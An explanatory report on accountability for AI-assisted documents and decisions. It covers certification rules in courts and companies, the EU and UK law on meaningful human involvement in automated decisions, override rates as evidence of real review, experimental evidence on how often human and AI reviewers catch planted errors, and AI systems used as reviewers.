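The Denver rule has the signer certify a process, namely that a person did the checking, while Barksdale's wording would have the signer certify the content itself. If a colleague checks the citations and misses a false one, a lawyer could truthfully sign the Denver certification but would have to show a reasonable inquiry under Barksdale's. Judge Nina Wang's *Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025) in Colorado requires both kinds of certification, because everyone who helped draft a filing must certify that a person reviewed any AI-drafted language for accuracy and that the citations refer to real cases.

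Other courts require disclosure or forbid AI. Yeary (2026) describes a rule in northern Texas that lawyers must disclose any use of generative AI on the first page of a brief, and a ban in western North Carolina. In June 2026 Connecticut's state judges required filers to independently verify all citations, authorities and evidence that AI produces, or risk losing the case (Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*). A uniform federal rule looks unlikely for now. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported in November that officials were close to shelving the project amid concerns about the burden on lawyers and how to define AI.

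In England, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, published interim proposals in early 2026. It saw no need for an AI declaration on written arguments that name a lawyer who takes professional responsibility for them. For trial witness statements, it proposed a declaration that AI had not generated or reworded the evidence. The difference makes sense because a lawyer can adopt an argument that someone else drafted, but the value of a witness statement depends on its being the witness's own account. It therefore matters who wrote the statement, in a way that it doesn't matter who wrote the manufacturer's energy table.

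### The argument for a named human signer

Most of these rules assume that a person should sign. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Someone must be answerable for the document.
2. Courts and regulators cannot sanction a model.
3. The prospect of a sanction makes people check.
4. The person who signs is able to check.

Few people dispute that someone must be answerable. Investors who lose money need someone to claim against, and a regulator needs someone to question. A model can't pay compensation, lose a licence or, as Sampath points out, give sworn testimony. In *Artificial Intelligence and Trust in the Chartered Accountancy Profession* (2026), the professional network Chartered Accountants Worldwide concludes that accountants cannot delegate accountability to AI systems, models or vendors. The paper also lists among AI's risks uncertainty over whether users or developers should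 answer for harm. A professional rule can make the accountant answerable for the work, but it does not settle what the vendor owes.

These two premises alone do not justify requiring a human signature, because a company can also pay fines and answer questions, which is why the AI Act allows a company to hold editorial responsibility. The case for requiring a named person to sign depends on whether the threat of a sanction leads that person to check the work, and whether that person is able to check it.

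The manufacturer's director can hardly check the content. Comparing 2,000 figures with their invoices, at five minutes per invoice, would take about 167 hours, or four working weeks. In two hours the director could compare 24. If the table contains ten errors, a random sample of 24 would include at least one of them only about 11% of the time. The director would also miss the omitted second meter. A heavier penalty would not change this, though it might make the director refuse to sign or demand better evidence from staff. Company law generally lets directors rely on others in good faith, partly because they cannot redo everyone's work.

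The director can examine the process by asking who tested the tool, on which invoices, and how staff looked for missing meters, but the director still has to ask the right questions. Sampath describes a client whose automated system approved payments that met every threshold rule, although the payment data was wrong. The company overpaid some vendors and underpaid others. An officer who asked whether the control was working would have been told that it was, because it checked payments against the thresholds without checking whether the data was correct.

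Lawyers are a better test of whether sanctions work, because they can look up a citation in minutes. In a Nevada case that Masnick (2026) recounts, a local lawyer working with the National Center on Sexual Exploitation filed a motion containing AI hallucinations. The other side spent much of its reply pointing them out. The Center's six lawyers on the case had not read that reply when they were asked to review the next brief. The amended motion, which one of them drafted, still relied on a case that did not exist. The lawyers had not checked, although by then they knew the court could sanction them.

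One repeated failure does not prove that the threat of sanctions is useless, because lawyers who check their work for fear of sanctions do not appear in any list of failures. The broader figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has collected 2,334 cases worldwide in which courts dealt with hallucinated material. According to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, the quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, the fall is weak evidence that lawyers are checking more.

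*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee, lists 100 confirmed or suspected incidents in Britain by October 2026. About 64% involved people representing themselves, who have no professional licence to lose, and 18% involved lawyers. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors, because nobody knows how many filings each group made with AI. Professional discipline does not prevent every error. A senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court more than a year after *Ayinde*, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory".

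So the threat of a sanction is at best a partial safeguard when the signer can easily check the content, and it mainly determines who takes the blame when the signer cannot.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish made this objection to automated systems in general in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame when a system they had limited control over fails, which protects the system and its makers.

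One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light indicated that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. Early accounts stressed the operators' errors, although the design of the control room had misled them.

A later accident shows how the law can divide blame between a company and the person supervising its automated system. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a woman who was crossing the road. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had not been watching the road and so deserved some of the blame. Federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture and its failure to guard against inattention,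 a known effect of supervising automation.

The objection fits some signers better than others. The Nevada lawyers had the time and means to look up their cases, so they were not in a crumple zone. A chief executive cannot check 2,000 figures but can choose the tool, delay publication or hire more reviewers, none of which Elish's operators could do. An analyst who gets an afternoon to review the whole energy table and then initials it is closest to a crumple zone. They did not choose the tool or the deadline, and automation bias may make the errors harder to notice.

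### Spreading the responsibility

One reply is to hold the organisation liable as well as the signer, as US court rules now generally do. The law review article *Federal Civil Procedure Rule 11* recounts that in 1989 the Supreme Court ruled in *Pavelic & LeFlore* that only the lawyer who signed a paper was liable under Rule 11, not the lawyer's firm. A 1993 amendment reversed this, and a firm now shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. The Nevada judge also refused to put all the blame on the local lawyer, and ordered the Center and the lawyer's firm to pay the other side's legal fees jointly.

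On 3 December 2026 the US Attorney General told prosecutors in a memorandum to assess whether a company's records reliably show what people instructed and decided about its AI and what the system did. The memorandum creates no new legal duties, according to Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*. Such records could show that a manager overruled an analyst who had warned about the deadline. If only the organisation is liable, shareholders pay the fine and the managers who made the decision may lose nothing.

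Another reply is sub-certification, in which the people who did the work sign for their own parts. Many US companies already collect such statements from staff before the chief executive and CFO sign. Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *SOX302 Certifications* (2020) explains that Section 302 does not apply to these employees. Their statements therefore support the officers' certifications but do not replace them. If the manufacturer has ten sites, each site manager could certify about 200 figures, which would take about 17 hours at five minutes per figure. The managers also know things the director doesn't, such as which site has a second meter and when the largest furnace stood idle.

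Sub-certification can also shift blame to more junior staff. If the company gives a site manager only two hours for those 200 figures, the manager can't check them properly but will still be blamed for any errors. Managers should sign only for what they had the time and information to check, and they need to be able to refuse.

The director can sign for the process, which is what a director controls, but vague wording makes that signature nearly worthless. "Our controls are effective" is an opinion, and under *New England Carpenters* an officer who sincerely holds it after a meaningful inquiry faces little risk of liability. The missing March gas invoice would, however, falsify a factual statement such as "Staff traced every figure in the energy table to an invoice". A director who had to sign that statement would have good reason to ask first for the list of untraced figures.

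## When human involvement in a decision counts as real

In the EU and the UK, special data protection rules apply when software alone makes certain decisions about individuals, such as whether to grant a loan, pay a benefit or an insurance claim, or reject a job applicant. Whether the rules apply therefore depends largely on whether a person really took part in the decision. The manufacturer's emissions figures fall outside these rules because they are not decisions about people, but the rules would matter if the company also used AI to rank job applicants.

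### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The EU's Court of Justice treats the right as a ban that applies even if nobody complains. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

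An organisation cannot escape Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's data protection authorities call this "fabricating human involvement" in guidelines quoted in the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), and they require oversight to be more than "a token gesture".

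The EU Court of Justice went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

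The Court held that the score could itself be a decision under Article 22. SCHUFA calculated it automatically, and the German court had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score was low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency needs one of the three exceptions to calculate it lawfully. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could not get an explanation from either party. The agency would not owe them one because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give one because it generally does not know how the agency calculated the score.

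The process may therefore still fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee signs the refusal. The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it.

Uber's case was simpler because the Dutch authority found no human involvement. In August 2026 it fined the company €824.99 million, the second-largest GDPR fine to date. The CNIL, the French authority that received the original complaint, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber's system deactivated the accounts of drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or had low customer ratings. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says that the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a spokesperson told Sterling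 that the company's policies include human reviews. But a policy does not show that anyone looked at a particular driver's case before the system blocked the account.

### The UK's replacement test

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The same wording applies to the police and other law-enforcement bodies under the part of the Data Protection Act 2018 headed *Automated individual decision-making*.

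Failing this test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. A UK organisation can generally let software make significant decisions alone if it informs people and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the regulator describing the change as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards". A UK lender whose staff barely look at applications can therefore admit that its decisions are automated and offer the safeguards, whereas an EU lender that cannot use an exception has to make its human review real or stop making decisions this way.

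The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance in March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making, the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
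- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement. A person also has to review the decision before the organisation applies it. If a bank freezes an account automatically and an employee reviews the freeze two days later, it was still an automated decision.

The ICO expects human involvement in every decision, so spot checks are not enough. An auditor checking a financial report can test a sample of invoices because investors care about the total. But if an employer reviews 5% of its automated rejections, the other 95% of rejected applicants have had no human involvement in their decisions, however good the sample results are.

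The guidance was apparently still a draft in mid-November, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed its products on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment tools and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight.

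### Oversight duties in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight but does not let organisations use it to avoid the rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits, recruiting staff, and pricing life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) explain which systems count as high-risk. Human involvement "has no effect on the classification", according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems* says the Commission's reason is that a person's involvement cannot change what the system is for or the area in which an organisation uses it.

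Article 14 applies to providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or put them on the market under their own name. They must design each system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
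- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that overseers must catch, and an overseer who knows about automation bias can still accept wrong outputs.

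A company can have both sets of duties. Data Protection Report lists creating an agent to sift CVs as one way a user can become a provider. The manufacturer might have to meet Article 14 as well as Article 26 if it built such an agent on a general-purpose model.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July, postponed them. The law firm Osborne Clarke gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

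### What a reviewer needs

The European and UK rules have different consequences but describe much the same reviewer. Suppose the manufacturer's tool ranks an applicant near the bottom because of a two-year gap in employment. The applicant explains in their cover letter that they were caring for a parent.

The reviewer first needs access to the underlying facts, which means the letter as well as the ranking. In the consultation draft of guidance it completed in July 2025, the Dutch authority wants reviewers to be able to consider information that the algorithm ignores. Its example is a warehouse worker whom an algorithm flags for clocking in late on the day of a dentist appointment. In a similar example, the ICO treats an HR manager's review of clocking-in data before warning an employee about lateness as meaningful involvement. But a manager who sees only the number of late arrivals would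 miss a reason such as a dentist appointment.

A competent reviewer has to understand both the decision and the tool. In hiring, for example, the reviewer has to know what the job requires and that the tool marks applicants down for gaps. The Dutch authority accepts that one person may not know enough about both, and suggests using a team in that case.

The reviewer also needs enough time to read the letter and the authority to put the applicant on the shortlist, and must be able to use that authority in practice. In another Dutch example, a manager sees at once that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee but has never learned how to correct the system.

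Finally, organisations should record what the reviewer examined and any disagreement with the tool. The ICO asks organisations to record how a person was involved. A log that shows only a click on "approve" would not show whether the reviewer read the letter.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, says that reviewers also need suitable intentions. It cites experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions, in which participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put their company's interests first. Freedom to overrule the tool does little for an applicant if the reviewer and the tool serve the same biased goal.

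### Reading only the summary

An insurer's AI tool summarises an 80-page claim file and recommends refusal because the policyholder reported a water leak three weeks late. In a letter on page 61, a plumber explains that the leak was hidden behind a wall until the day before the report. The summary leaves this out. The reviewer is an experienced claims handler with an hour to spare and full authority to pay the claim, but reads only the summary and agrees with the refusal.

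This review fails because the reviewer lacked the key fact. More time or authority would not have helped. The ICO's draft requires reviewers to consider the relevant data behind a decision, and the FRC's guidance has auditors read board minutes themselves for the same reason.

When AI writes the summary and recommendation for an insurance claim, and a manager decides from these alone, nobody has read the file. Managers have always decided claims from summaries by junior colleagues, but those colleagues had read the file, and their judgement was part of the decision.

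The reviewer may not need to read all 80 pages. They could use the summary as a guide, then read the policyholder's account and the documents that bear on the reason for refusal. If they followed only the summary's citations, they would not find the plumber's letter.

### Ninety seconds a case

A benefits office that allows 90 seconds a case expects each reviewer to make 280 decisions in a seven-hour day. Whether 90 seconds is enough depends on the decision, and the Dutch authority does not set a minimum. In the EDPS's example, judging whether a driver in a photograph is committing an offence takes longer than confirming that the photograph shows someone driving.

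In 90 seconds, an HR manager could probably check that a late arrival was recorded for the right employee and look for an approved absence. Reading a 60-page disability file would take an hour, even at a minute a page. The office can set a realistic review time by timing staff as they read the documents that could change the outcome.

Reviewers who average 90 seconds per case may still spend an hour on the hard ones, if most cases are simple. If 90 seconds is the limit for every case, they have to decide the hard ones without reading them in full.

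The time it takes to disagree also matters. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and overturning it takes ten minutes of paperwork, each disagreement uses the time for almost seven cases. A reviewer with a daily target will soon learn to agree. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that benefit claimants had reported and issued debt notices when they differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review. The EDPS attributes this partly to targets that rewarded volume over accuracy.

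### Agreeing 99% of the time

Suppose a bank's tool makes 10,000 recommendations on loans and 100 of them are wrong. Two reviewers each overturn 100 recommendations, so both agree with the tool 99% of the time. The first reads every file and overturns exactly the 100 that are wrong. The second reads nothing and overturns 100 at random, which on average corrects one error and turns 99 correct recommendations into wrong ones, leaving 198 errors.

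The override rate is the share of recommendations that a reviewer overturns. It depends on the tool's error rate *e*, the reviewer's catch rate *c*, which is the share of errors they find, and the share *f* of correct recommendations that they wrongly overturn:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The careful reviewer's override rate is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0, or 1%. The random reviewer's is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, which is also 1%. The bank therefore cannot tell from the override rate alone which reviewer it has.

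The careful reviewer would meet the ICO's criteria, which concern how a person reviews a decision and not how often they disagree. SCHUFA is harder for the bank to answer, because the Court relied on the fact that low scores almost always led to refusals. The bank's best argument is that agreeing with a score is different from drawing on it. It could support this by having the reviewer decide some cases before seeing the recommendation, a test the Dutch authority also suggests. If the reviewer reaches nearly the same decisions from the files alone, the score probably does not determine them. It is unclear from the judgment whether a court would accept this.

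### Override rates as evidence

An override rate is more informative when the bank knows roughly how often the tool is wrong. If the tool is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who catches half of the errors should overturn about five recommendations in 1,000. The chance that this reviewer would overturn none of the 1,000 is about 0.7%, so seeing no overrides would be strong evidence that the reviewer catches fewer than half of the errors.

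A high override rate is harder to interpret. The reviewer may be diligent, or may distrust the tool even when it is right, or the tool may have become worse. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) proposes a design for AI that writes medication instructions, and treats repeated overrides of the same kind as a possible sign that the tool has become worse.

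The main objection to using override rates is that organisations can manipulate them. If a regulator accepted a 2% override rate as proof of real review, a bank could tell staff to overturn one recommendation in 50. Staff would probably choose small loans, where a mistake costs the bank least, and enter a standard reason. The bank would meet the target without reviewing anything properly, and some applicants would get worse decisions.

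This is a good argument against setting a target for the rate, but the rate is still worth looking at. The Dutch authority calls it a starting point for further investigation, and also suggests deliberately giving reviewers misleading data or wrong outputs to see whether they notice. Planting errors in this way directly measures the share that reviewers catch. At an error rate of 1%, 500 ordinary cases contain only about five errors, which is too few to judge a reviewer by, but the bank could add 50 of its own and remove them before they affected a real applicant. A bank could cheat on this test too, by planting obvious errors or warning staff in advance, so someone outside the department should choose the errors. Complaints and successful appeals also provide evidence, and the bank has less control over them.

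Monitoring can also discourage the disagreement it is supposed to detect. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but their handbook stated that the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled a trainer warning that the ministry would check changes and that staff would "have to explain themselves". Advisers rarely changed a category. The ministry could have concluded from the override rate alone that the algorithm was almost always right. Advisers who accepted the algorithm's category did not face the same scrutiny. If they had also had to give a short reason for agreeing, disagreeing would have put advisers at less of a disadvantage.

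## How often reviewers catch AI errors

A bank can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting some among their cases. Researchers have used the same method with doctors, teachers and scientists. Every rule that relies on a person's sign-off assumes that this share is reasonably high. Many experiments instead measure how much worse people do when the AI's advice is wrong.

### Automation bias before generative AI

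Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports an experiment in which some participants in a simulated flight task had a reliable but imperfect automated aid. These participants did worse at monitoring than people without the aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

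Experience reduces reviewers' bias toward accepting AI suggestions but does not remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The 45.5% is close to the rate at which very experienced radiologists caught wrong suggestions, because giving the correct rating meant rejecting the suggestion.

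Ben Green drew on such findings in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people cannot do the oversight most of the policies expect. Green argues that requiring this oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and shifts blame to front-line staff. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before they adopt it.

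Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in decision tasks, and results were better in tasks where people created content. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the people, and to fall short when it was the AI. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most did not involve today's generative AI.

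### Doctors

In a trial in Pakistan in mid-2025, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of the doctors the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the doctors with unaltered recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

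That gap is an average over six cases, only three of which contained errors. Doctors' preferred diagnoses were right 76.1% of the time in the group given errors and 90.5% of the time in the other group. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the group given errors was right in about 62% of the altered ones, since the average of 90.5% and 61.7% is 76.1%. This is a rough estimate of how often they caught the errors. It may be too high, because it could include doctors who reached the right diagnosis without looking at the recommendation.

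The comparison group had good AI advice, so the trial can't show whether doctors would have done better with no AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a simulated study of 223 health professionals, did compare results with a baseline. Correct AI advice made a right decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice pushed accuracy below the baseline.

Doctors who check AI-drafted notes are closer to the manager who reviews the manufacturer's draft statement. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song and colleagues (2025) had six emergency physicians write discharge notes from AI drafts. They audited 50 drafts, without planting any errors, and found one invention and six omissions. The invented passage described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it and the least experienced left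 it in, so the catch rate of 83% is based on a single error.

The omissions are harder to judge. Of the 36 notes that physicians wrote by hand for the same six cases, 21 left out the same item, so many of the omitted details may have been unimportant.

Review can also remove most errors from a poor draft. The review article *For the record* cites a study in which review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a wrongly transcribed word often makes its sentence nonsensical, so it is easier to notice than a fluent statement that generative AI has made up.

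*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary medical practice, reports that a classifier using doctors' notes could barely do better than chance at identifying which consultations had used the chatbot. This is good evidence that doctors didn't copy the AI wholesale. It doesn't show how often doctors catch the AI's errors, because a doctor can write an independent note and still overlook an error in the AI's assessment.

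### Teachers and civil servants

Reviewers can leave an error partly uncorrected even when the evidence is in front of them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10, with a list of which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, for which the fair mark was 8, and others saw one with only one correct answer, for which it was 2. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and the other half that an AI had.

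When the mark of 5 they were shown was too harsh, teachers' own marks were an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if they believed a colleague had given the 5, and 1.59 points if they believed an AI had. Goulas and colleagues' regression put the difference at 22%, which is larger than the raw averages suggest. When the 5 was too generous, it made no significant difference whether teachers believed it came from a colleague or an AI. Younger, highly educated and technologically confident teachers deferred most to the AI.

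The AI label mattered less than the starting mark. Leaving the harsh 5 unchanged would have put a teacher 3 points off, and the teachers corrected only about half of that error whichever label they saw. A company that tests its reviewers should therefore plant errors in both directions and should not assume that people check a colleague's work much better than an AI's.

Most evidence on civil servants concerns older kinds of algorithm. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found that they were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, so the participants may have been unusually wary of algorithms.

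### Auditors, lawyers and analysts

Experiments with auditors have examined the opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it came from AI. Gies Business (2026), the University of Illinois's business school, describes two experiments in which auditors who felt their technical skills were inadequate defensively gave such advice less weight. ICPAS (2026), the Illinois accountants' society, describes the design of what appears to be one of these experiments. A client's managers proposed an aggressive discount rate, the rate that converts future cash flows into a present value. In every version, a valuation specialist warned that the rate was aggressive, and the researchers varied only how heavily the specialist relied on AI.

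An auditor who ignores that warning lets the managers' error through, although the AI was right. The researchers tested a remedy, which was to have auditors write about their strongest skills beforehand. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters proposed two further experiments. They predict that auditors who use generative AI become less motivated and then show poorer judgment in a later task.

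There is no figure for how often lawyers catch AI errors. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, cites studies in which general-purpose models answered 58–82% of questions about case law wrongly, and commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers 17–33% of the time. These studies measured how often particular tools failed at one point in time, but not how severe the errors were or how likely a lawyer was to notice them. New York's courts nevertheless adopted a model rule under which a signature certifies careful review. Williams, who works at one of those courts, calls this substituting process for evidence. Williams also argues that when a draft omits a controlling precedent, review can't discharge the lawyer's duty even in principle, because the lawyer would have to redo the research to find the precedent.

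Analysts who check published research have done no better with AI than without it. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), researchers tried to reproduce the results of social science papers. Abel Brodeur and colleagues released an earlier version of the study in 2025, with 288 researchers in 103 teams. On average, the teams without AI found 0.7 more major errors than the teams that used it as an assistant, and 1.1 more than the teams that let it lead. The AI tools were from 2024, so the ranking might differ with current ones.

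### What changes the catch rate

The planted errors in these experiments are much more common than many real ones. They appeared in half of the Pakistani doctors' cases and 30% of the later mammograms, and every teacher saw a wrong mark. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 study by Grolleau and colleagues in which physicians found hallucinations in 2 of 100 clinical summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Omissions were still common, at 25 in 100.

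People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner report that volunteers searching simulated X-ray images of luggage for tools missed 7% of them when half of the bags contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the same happens with invoices, a reviewer who catches most errors in a test full of them may catch a much smaller share in the manufacturer's table, where errors might be 200 figures apart.

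Time pressure probably lowers the catch rate too. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, and many reviewers have less. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found that people with more time to decide stayed less close to the AI's prediction. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident wording worsens automation bias, but the studies it reviews did not test this directly.

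Citations help if the reviewer can use them to check the answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Sunnie Kim and colleagues separated the effects of explanations and sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources made them rely less on incorrect ones.

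It also helps if reviewers form their own view first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested interfaces that made people think before accepting advice, for example by asking for a decision before showing the AI's. The 199 participants followed wrong advice less often with these interfaces than with ordinary explanations. But participants liked the most effective designs least, so an employer who lets staff choose the interface may lose the benefit.

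General awareness that AI makes mistakes is not enough to make reviewers catch them. In the survey *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), 70% of respondents knew that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. The doctors in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about its limits.

Warnings about particular cases can help reviewers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly divided 72 AI-trained physicians into two groups. Both groups diagnosed six cases using one ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation per case, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher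 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That is about half of the 14 points that doctors lost because of planted errors in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different models. Qazi and colleagues gave both kinds of information together, so their result doesn't show whether the traffic light would work alone. The interval is also wide enough that the true benefit could be quite small.

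### AI as the reviewer

AI can check far more material than a person, and some results are impressive. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, built a system that carries out scientific research and a separate "audit agent" that examines its records. They planted false claims in those records, and the audit agent achieved an F1 score of 96.5%. This score combines recall, which is another name for the catch rate, with precision, the share of flagged items that really are errors:

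F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In one test, scientists who worked with the audit agent found 14 times as many valid errors as those who reviewed the work by hand. The manual reviewers had only the paper and the code, so part of the advantage may come from the fuller records that the agent could search. The ratio also doesn't show what share of the errors each group caught, since a rise from 1% to 14% and a rise from 7% to 98% are both fourteenfold.

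A model can catch most errors in legal citations and still raise many false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and had five models look for them. GPT-5, which could search for the sources, had a recall of 84.4% but an F1 score of only 55.0%. If both figures come from the same results, its precision was about 41%, so nearly six in ten of its alarms were false. All five models had trouble with subtle errors. GPT-5 needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, which makes this kind of check expensive.

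The choice of model and instructions can greatly affect how many errors an AI reviewer finds. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on real scientific papers with planted errors of four types and three levels of severity. With the same one-sentence prompt, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found. A different prompt raised the share found by one system, Claude Code, by more than 30 points, mainly because it began using its tools extensively. Two smaller models trained specifically to review papers found almost nothing. A company's statement that AI has checked a report therefore means little unless it names the model and describes how it was instructed and tested.

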